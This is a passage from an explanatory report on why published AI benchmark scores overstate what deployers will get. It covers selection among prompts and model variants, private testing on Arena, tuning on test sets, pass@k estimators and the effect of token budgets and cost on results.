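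This is compatible with the decline that McLean and Pontiff found. A factor replicates if its return is reliably above zero, and a return that falls by 26% can still be well above zero. Selection can exaggerate a real effect. This is probably also what happens with AI models, which can clearly answer difficult questions, so the practical problem is estimating how many points to subtract from the score.

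### The size of the effect on a benchmark

An AI evaluator who tries several prompts, temperatures or scaffolds on the same benchmark and publishes the best result is in the analyst's position. Take 77%, the midpoint of gpt-oss's scores in Epoch AI's runs on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. With one attempt per question, the standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points.

If ten configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.57 standard errors too high, which is 4.7 points when the standard error is 3.0 points. The evaluator would publish nearly 82% for a model that a deployer should expect to score 77% on new questions of the same kind.

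The errors are not independent, however, because every configuration answers the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, all ten scores are too high. This shared error can mislead a reader about how good the model is, but it doesn't give one configuration an advantage over another.

Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, discusses the same problem for investments. A result called Slepian's lemma shows that the maximum of several normal variables tends to be lower when they are more strongly correlated. The size of the reduction is easy to work out in a simple model that Pav uses, where every pair has the same correlation ρ. Write the error of configuration i, in standard errors, as

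√ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × uᵢ,

where c is the luck that all configurations share and uᵢ is the luck of configuration i alone. The shared part averages zero and moves every score equally, so picking the maximum affects only the second part. The expected gain is therefore

√(1 − ρ) × standard error × E[max_N].

At a correlation ρ of 0.7, √(1 − ρ) is 0.55, so the gain from ten configurations falls from 4.7 points to 2.6. The table gives the gain for larger searches on the same 198 questions.

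| Equally good configurations tried | Expected best, in standard errors | Gain with independent errors | Gain at a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 45 | 2.24 | 6.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.53 | 7.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 9.7 points | 5.3 points |

The correlation of 0.7 is only an illustration. An evaluator who has kept the results for each question can estimate the real correlation by checking how often two configurations get the same questions right and wrong. Two slightly different wordings of a prompt will probably be more correlated than two different scaffolds, so trying several wordings should inflate the best score less than trying several scaffolds.

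The formula can also give a minimum benchmark size, much like the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected gain below g, with a true score of p, the evaluator needs about

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) × (E[max_N]/g)² questions.

For a 77% score and a correlation of 0.7 between configurations, limiting the expected inflation to one point takes about 1,300 questions when choosing the best of ten configurations and 3,400 when choosing the best of a hundred. GPQA-Diamond is far too small for either. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, is large enough for ten configurations but not for a hundred.

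The example so far assumes that all ten configurations are equally good. In practice, some prompts and scaffolds are better than others, and trying several is a sensible way to find them. Suppose the configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same as the noise specific to each configuration. The highest score will then be about 3.6 points above the average, but only half of that lead will be real, so a deployer who copies the configuration will gain about 1.8 points over the average configuration.

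### Splitting the questions

An evaluator can run the symmetric-split test on a benchmark by replacing periods with questions. Each row of the table is a question, each column is a configuration, and each cell is the mark, or the average mark if there were several attempts. Questions have no natural order, so the evaluator can shuffle them before making the blocks, but should keep questions that share a text or a data set in the same block. GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions divide into 18 blocks of 11, which gives 48,620 splits.

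In an invented example, an evaluator tests three configurations on four blocks of 50 questions each. Configuration A gets 44, 36, 41 and 36 right, B gets 38, 39, 37 and 41, and C gets 36, 40, 35 and 38. A has the best score over all 200 questions, 78.5%, and the evaluator would publish that figure. There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner and its score there | Winner's score on the other two | Winner's place on the other two |
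|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 80% | 77% | 2nd |
| 3 and 4 | B, 78% | 77% | 2nd |
| 1 and 3 | A, 85% | 72% | 3rd |
| 2 and 4 | B, 80% | 75% | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | A, 80% | 77% | 1st |
| 2 and 3 | A, 77% | 80% | 1st |

The winner comes last, and therefore below the median, in one of the six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 17%. That estimate is very coarse with only three configurations, and the scores are more informative. The winner averages 80.0% on the questions used to choose it and 76.3% on the others, a drop of 3.7 points. Choosing on all 200 questions is less noisy than choosing on 100, so the published 78.5% is probably inflated by less, perhaps 2.6 points if the configurations are about equally good.

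The test covers only the choice between finished configurations. If a developer wrote prompt A after reading the model's mistakes on all 200 questions, the prompt may suit both halves and rank first on each of them in every split. The same happens if the questions were in the model's training data. To test the tuning as well, the developer would have to repeat the whole process, from the first draft of the prompt, using only half of the questions.

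Outsiders can rarely run the test because they see at most one column of the table. Developers usually keep the rest to themselves, as when companies privately tried several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

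## Selection of variants, settings and tasks in published AI results

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their matches. Ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

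A lead of 11 points therefore means winning 51.6% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and use the scores to decide which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often they do this. They used records of 2 million battles (head-to-head comparisons between models) and audited 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's public data left out private tests, so between January and March 2025 they also collected 5,864 battles themselves, asking the models who had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta, all tested shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. These counts are approximate, since several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT.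 The model that Meta published reached second place, according to the conference version of the paper.

Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to get too few battles. Arena also has an interest in defending its ranking.

### How many points the choice is worth

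Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several variants and publishes only the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their list of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. By the formula for the expected maximum, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 64 points to produce the first result and about 26 to produce the second. Noise in the votes can't produce that much variation, because the standard error of a score based on n votes is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Nearly all of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between the variants, and Singh and colleagues had to assume how large those differences were.

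Arena objected that this assumption was arbitrary and determined the result. The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate luck from the choice of a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is close to that of Singh and colleagues. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 17.7 points, while Arena's simulation gave about 11 and the expected-maximum formula gives 14. For 27 identical variants, the expected-maximum formula gives 13 points with 3,000 votes each and 22 with 1,000, the fewest that Arena accepts.

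Luck matters less when the variants differ more in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 48 points above the average variant, with only about 4 of those points due to luck. Users of the released model will then get nearly the published quality, at least on the kinds of questions that Arena's users ask. Submitting many variants mainly hurts competitors that submit only one. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose among several.

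"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment from March 2025 in which Arena received two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without being told that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the intervals around the identical copies' scores overlap. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real. Two pairs are too few to estimate the average gain from private testing. But the ranking was so crowded that the 17-point gap, equivalent to winning 52.4% of head-to-head votes, moved a model past four others.

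*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated larger gains by resampling 4,676 Arena matches under different evaluation set-ups. Picking the best of 27 trials added 32 to 56 points. The gain should be smaller on the live leaderboard, where the median model has 3,464 votes of its own when it joins.

### Arena's policy since the dispute

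In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply a similar label to any model that a developer tested privately before release. The label stays until there are "enough" fresh votes, but neither version gives a number.

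Developers may still test as many variants as Arena's system can handle. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a model during the test. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. It now requires a developer that launches a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This rule would have covered the customised Llama 4 that Willison (2025) discusses.

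Fresh votes are a good remedy because users cast them after the developer has made its choice. A score based only on these votes would have no inflation from that choice. If Arena combines them with the old votes, some of the inflation remains. For a model with 3,000 votes from before release and 2,000 from after, the combined score keeps 60% of it, so an 11-point inflation falls only to about 7.

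Fresh votes also don't reveal the scores of the variants the company dropped. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. Willison found this disappointing because, in his view, hiding the other results encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives the public of information about how well they are doing.

A company can also report scores from a different model variant for each benchmark. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had done this. Each score may be accurate for the variant that produced it, but a deployer can't get all of them from any one model.

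### Tuning on the test

Developers can also tune a prompt or scaffold on the test itself by making a change, rerunning the benchmark, keeping the change if the score rises, and repeating. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks this kind of tuning.

Tuning a scaffold one change at a time can inflate a score faster than choosing among finished set-ups. Suppose each change alters the result on 20 of 500 tasks, and is as likely to turn a failure into a success as the reverse. The score then moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of √20 tasks, or 0.9 points. Keeping a change only when the score rises gains an average of 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.36 points. If the effects add up, ten rounds raise the score by 3.6 points without making the scaffold any better on new tasks. A developer who instead made ten separate changes to the original scaffold and picked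 the best result would gain about 1.4 points from the same number of runs. Ten decisions to keep or discard a change select from 1,024 possible combinations, so the number of runs understates how many set-ups were effectively searched.

Developers can avoid fitting a system to the test by tuning it on a separate set of tasks and running the test once. Keeping the two sets separate is harder on Arena, where users write the questions and often ask the same ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

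To measure how much training on Arena prompts helps, researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
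| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, decides which model wins on ArenaHard. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many Arena points such training adds. It is still good evidence that training on one benchmark's kind of question can greatly improve results there without improving them elsewhere.

Access to Arena data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. Private testing adds to a company's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Under its current policy, Arena also gives developers conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models, so a private variant gives a company useful data as well as another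 chance at a high score.

### Missing tasks

Leaving out tasks can also change a score. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. There is no sign that it picked the problems to suit its models, but the 23 missing problems could still change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

A model that solves 334 of the 477 problems scores 70.0%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. If the missing problems are a random sample, the typical error is under half a point, but it could approach 3.2 points if the problems that were hardest to run were also the hardest to solve. Publishing the list of missing problems would let others compare models on the same 477.

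Developers can also leave out an entire benchmark. Mistral published no GPQA-Diamond score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's result when it compared reported scores with its own.

### Independent reruns and held-out questions

In that comparison, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and calculated

z = (reported score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error of Epoch AI's score.

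None of the differences had a z-score close to 1.96 in either direction, the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. The largest difference in a company's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a reported score of 69.8% and scored 67.0% in Epoch AI's test. The standard error was 2.8 points, which gives a z-score of 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations, such as reporting a majority vote over many attempts without disclosing it, but weaker evidence against small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the test could detect only differences of about 4 to 6 points or more. The seven scores that developers reported themselves were on average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, which could be noise or slight inflation. Because Epoch AI used the same 198 questions as the developers, a model or prompt tuned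 to those questions would do well in both tests, and only new questions could reveal the tuning.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split each of 14 public benchmarks in half, found the top model on one half and scored it on the other. They repeated this 200 times. The winner's average score differed by 2.4 points between the halves, mostly because it did worse on the half not used to select it.

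Scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on all of it, so Xu and colleagues used a different method for the full leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified.

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and find the top entry on them.
2. Record how much higher that entry scored on the draw than on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because a score from 500 tasks is less noisy than one from 268.

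The top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, was inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks studied, the estimated inflation averaged 1.3 points and exceeded one point on seven of them.

The order of the leaders was less reliable than their scores. Two entries shared first place on SWE-bench Verified, but each came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 of the 173 entries, although they could sort the whole list into 15 tiers. With different questions of the same kind, the best score would therefore probably fall by about a point and the order of the leaders would change, but the broad ranking would stay the same.

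That conclusion doesn't extend to questions written after the developers finished tuning, because splitting a benchmark can't detect tuning or training on all of it. Comparing a public benchmark with a newer one doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. The top score on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark in the study, was 44.3%, but its tasks and entrants differ from those of SWE-bench Verified, so most of the 35-point gap may have causes other than selection.

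### Small tests, close contests and hidden trials

The estimates by Xu and colleagues vary a lot between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Estimated inflation | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 3.9 points | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 3.1 points | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 84.2% | 2.2 points | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 0.2 points | 1 of 7 |
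| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 0.9 points | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 0.1 points | 2 of 63 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the most inflation. Inflation also differs between Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom, which both have 114 tasks. The Telecom leader was clearly ahead of the other models and completed almost every task, so luck could add little to its score. In Retail, five models scored closely enough for luck to determine which came first.

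Even slight score inflation matters when the leading models are close. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Rankings based on votes are fragile for the same reason. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models are at the top.

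These estimates cover only the luck in ranking published entries. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked how many unpublished variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a rival stopped being convincing. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was not statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one variant.

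For the few larger leads, the answer depends on how strongly the hidden variants' scores correlated. Under the assumptions Yang and Chen tried, 27 related variants inflated a result about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. Across 12 families of public models, the median correlation between the scores of related variants was 0.71, close to the 0.7 in the earlier GPQA-Diamond example.

Outsiders can't measure this correlation for variants that a company keeps private, and it is hard to estimate even for public ones. In one family that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.46 when they treated each question as a separate draw and 0.92 when they treated each MMLU subject as a separate draw.

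The top model on the leaderboard's original version led by 2.6 standard errors. In Yang and Chen's simplest calculation, that lead remained significant with 27 variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. With minimum correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, it was significant for at most 13 to 17 variants. Allowing for errors in the estimated inputs raises the correlation needed for 27 variants to 0.85. A lead of 3.0 standard errors on the newer version remained significant with 27 variants under all the assumptions in their main comparison.

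## Sampling and compute budgets

Even with the same model, prompt and tools, a deployer will often get a lower score than the reporter if it pays for less computation, and can get a higher one if it pays for more. This is the budget step in the breakdown of the shortfall.

### Ways to use more computation

The simplest way to use more compute is to raise the effort setting, so that the model reasons for longer before it answers. A model with tools can also work for longer, reading more files, running more tests and backtracking when something fails. Runs are often longer at higher effort. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 took an average of 103 turns per task at its top effort setting on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and 76 turns two settings lower.

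Longer reasoning and longer runs both follow a single line of work, so an early misunderstanding can spoil everything after it. The alternative is to sample several answers separately and choose one. In a majority vote, the system submits the most common answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. This suits questions with a short answer, such as a number, but not contracts or long computer programs, where no two answers will match. In best-of-n, a checker scores n answers and the system submits the one with the highest score. The checker can be a program that runs tests or another model. With repeated submission, the model submits an answer and tries again if it is told the answer is wrong.

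Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that evaluators should report which of these procedures they used as well as the size of the budget, because the procedures fail in different ways and can produce different scores with the same number of tokens.

More computation can also make results worse, as it did for Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode. In Anthropic's November benchmark table, the FrontierCode 2.0 scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium) and Fable 5.2 (at "xhigh") also come from settings below the maximum, presumably because the models did better there.

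### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over its tasks. This is the score a deployer would get by sampling k answers and using a perfect checker to choose among them. pass^k is the average probability that all k attempts succeed, so it measures the consistency that many buyers need.

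An evaluator doesn't know p, so it makes N attempts and counts the number of correct ones, c. Putting c/N into the formula in place of p gives a pass@k that is too low on average. If p is 30% and N is 10, for example, the true pass@5 is 83.2%, but this method gives an average of 76.0%. The standard estimator instead asks how often a random choice of k of the N attempts would include a correct one:

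estimated pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%. With 1 correct attempt, the estimate is 50%. Averaged over all possible numbers of correct attempts, weighted by probability, the estimate equals the true 83.2%. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(N, k). Both estimators need N to be at least k, so an evaluator with five attempts per task can't use them to estimate pass@8 or pass^8.

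The average success rate doesn't determine either measure. The table below compares three imaginary models that all score 30% on a single attempt.

| Success rate on each task | pass@8 | At least 5 of 8 correct | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.007% |
| 60% on half of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50.0% | 29.7% | 0.8% |
| 100% on three tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

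A reader who sees only the 30% can't tell whether more attempts would help a lot or not at all. The number of attempts can also change which model scores higher. If training raises the success rate on the solvable half of the tasks from 60% to 70%, that model's average becomes 35%. With one attempt per task, it now beats the model that has a 30% success rate on every task, but with eight attempts it still loses, 50% to 94%. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the same formulas to examine how gains from training can persist or reverse as the number of attempts grows.

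A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guesses at random has a pass@8 of 90%.

### Choosing among the answers

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, eight attempts will include a correct answer 94% of the time. But a deployer who can't tell which answers are correct can only pick one at random. That answer will be right 30% of the time, the same as with one attempt, and will cost eight times as much.

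Voting may help, depending on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. If they are all different, two correct answers out of eight are enough to win, and at least two are correct 74% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer needs at least five of the eight votes to win outright, which happens only 6% of the time. Voting can therefore make a system much worse on questions with a common wrong answer.

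Hariri and colleagues tested 20 model configurations on 120 questions from mathematics competitions, collecting 80 answers to each question from each configuration. The configuration with the best single-attempt score, an open Qwen3 model, scored 75.6%. At least one of its 80 answers was correct on 91.7% of the questions, but a vote among all 80 scored only 78.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest average probability per token, according to the model, scored 65.8%, which is lower than the single-attempt score. All 80 answers were correct on 43.3% of the questions.

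A second model can serve as the checker. Hariri and colleagues had a Qwen3.6 model grade each answer to 186 newer competition problems without seeing the correct answers, then chose the highest-graded answer for each problem.

| Model that answered | pass@80 | Accuracy of the chosen answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |
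| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |

This is a favourable case for a checker, since competition problems have definite answers, and the comparison doesn't count the cost of grading.

A short calculation shows why a checker must be more accurate when the task is harder. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the deployer submits the first accepted answer. Each attempt ends the search with a correct answer with probability p, and with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. After k attempts,

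chance of submitting a correct answer = [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − f))^k] × p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, and the deployer uses the first answer that a checker accepts. With eight attempts and a perfect checker, the deployer gets a correct answer 94% of the time. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, this falls to 79%. On a harder task that the model solves on 3% of attempts, the same checker limits the deployer to 24%, however many attempts the model makes, because most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

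Whether a deployer can use a reported pass@k depends on its line of work. A software company with thorough tests can get close to the reported score, as can a mathematician writing computer-checkable proofs. A law firm that asks for eight drafts of a contract has to pay someone to read them. Even in software, the deployer has to write tests for its own bug, whereas the benchmark provides tests.

### How much larger budgets add

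Measuring the effect of the compute budget requires varying it while holding the model, tasks and scaffold fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

Their main experiment used six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed up to 999 submissions per run and 5 to 30 million tokens, which they describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. Each model made ten runs per task. In five, it was told whether each submission was correct (or, in medicine, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other five, it was told only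 that its answer had been saved. A run also ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. They added existing AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, also with five runs per task, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

The table shows the average gain in the main experiment from raising the token limit above its usual published value. Where published limits vary, the baseline is the highest one.

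| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the study | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
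| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points.

The gains on the two software benchmarks look tiny mainly because they are measured from a high starting limit. Terminal-Bench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks. A deployer with a limit of 1 million tokens should expect to lose much more than the table suggests, while one that already allows 10 million has little to gain from raising the limit.

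HealthBench is an exception, with all six models' scores levelling off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that answering the questions may depend on what a model already knows, or that the scaffold or the grading may hide an improvement. A model answering a medical question without tools also can't test its answer the way a model writing code can test a program by running it.

McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs helped more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark they tested. They counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38. One long run succeeded 50.1% of the time, while at least one of ten short runs succeeded 78.4% of the time. Some of this gain may come from grading errors. The grader was an older OpenAI model, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard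 deviation of 0.24, where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that holds for an average and not for the best of ten runs. With errors of that size, an answer that deserves 0.20 will score above 0.38 about 23% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of ten such answers will do so 92% of the time. The actual errors tend to repeat on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

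On HLE, splitting the budget into ten short runs raised the result from 41.7% to 60.6%. Grading errors explain very little of this gain, since the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in a check. McFadyen and colleagues had also removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't guess the answers. Splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 points on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run.

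Feedback on correctness made the largest difference on HLE. Between the first submission and the best later result, scores rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Few deployers could obtain the 25.2-point gain, because someone who can tell the model that its answer to an expert question is wrong usually knows the right answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a test suite could supply the feedback, scores rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

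McFadyen and colleagues also scored the results without feedback generously, counting a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, although neither the model nor a user would know which one. When they scored only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Results didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working solution kept it.

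A deployer's score can be lower or higher than the reported one if their token budgets differ. If a developer reports a FrontierMath score with a limit of 10 million tokens and a deployer allows 1 million, the deployer should expect a score about 12 points lower. If the limits are reversed, the deployer's score should be about 12 points higher. Reports often omit the information needed to tell which case applies. Of 61 published sources of benchmark results that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions were allowed.

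A claim that a model outperformed humans can also depend on multiple attempts. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed everyone who had taken a two-hour engineering exam that Anthropic gives to job candidates. That result relied on "parallel test-time compute", meaning several attempts at once, so a customer who runs the model once should expect a lower score.

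### Token limits and long tasks

A token limit that is ample for short tasks can make long ones impossible. Across AISI's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

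The token limit affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds with a given probability. AISI uses a probability of 80% for its cybersecurity tasks. When the limit rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI says its longest task takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation and the sevenfold increase is only approximate. For one recent model with a shorter horizon, AISI reports a rise from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Both times are well within the range of the tasks, and the increase is still sixfold.

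The token limit also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the year before the study, the trend in the horizon is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Testing with the same low limit every year will therefore underestimate both the current level of capability and the rate of improvement.

There is no obvious point at which to stop raising the token limit. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with the logarithm of the computation and showed no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with the security company Irregular, likewise found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might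 reach 30% with 50 million, which is a large enough change to matter in a risk assessment. That increase works out to about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

Raising a model's effort setting can also make it reach its token cap more often. When Hariri and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on the 186 competition problems, it reached the cap of 81,920 tokens in 16% of its high-effort answers and none of its low-effort ones. A deployer that raises the effort setting but not the token cap may pay for many unfinished answers.

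### The cost of a result

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic currently charges $8 for every million tokens of input (the text sent to the model) and $40 for every million of output. Input already processed and stored in a cache costs $0.20 per million tokens. The cache matters because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so most of the tokens in a long run are repeats.

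This example assumes a run of 50 million tokens, of which 48 million are read from the cache, 1.5 million are new input and 0.5 million are output. That split is plausible for a long run.

| Part of the run | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 48 million tokens from the cache | $0.20 | $9.60 |
| 1.5 million tokens of new input | $10, including a 25% charge for storing it | $15.00 |
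| 0.5 million tokens of output | $40 | $20.00 |
| Total | | $44.60 |

The storage charge is the premium customers paid for Fable 5.1. Without the cache, the same run would cost $416. For comparison, AISI's runs on earlier models, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most companies can afford one such run, but at $44.60 per run, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main cybersecurity set would cost about $16,000.

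A lower price per token doesn't always make the work cheaper. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, notes that Fable 5.2's tokens are priced 20% below Fable 5.1's, but that it cost roughly twice as much per task at maximum effort in independent tests. If the mix of tokens was similar, the newer model must have used about 2.5 times as many. Costs also vary from one attempt to the next. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated each question five times in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* and found that the number of tokens could vary widely even when the model answered correctly every time. A cap set at the average cost would therefore cut off some runs that were on course to succeed.

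A few testers now publish costs alongside scores. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index. The score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at maximum, while output tokens for the whole index rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million. Artificial Analysis also reported the cost per task for the most expensive settings and for two other models.

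| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 66 | $3.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
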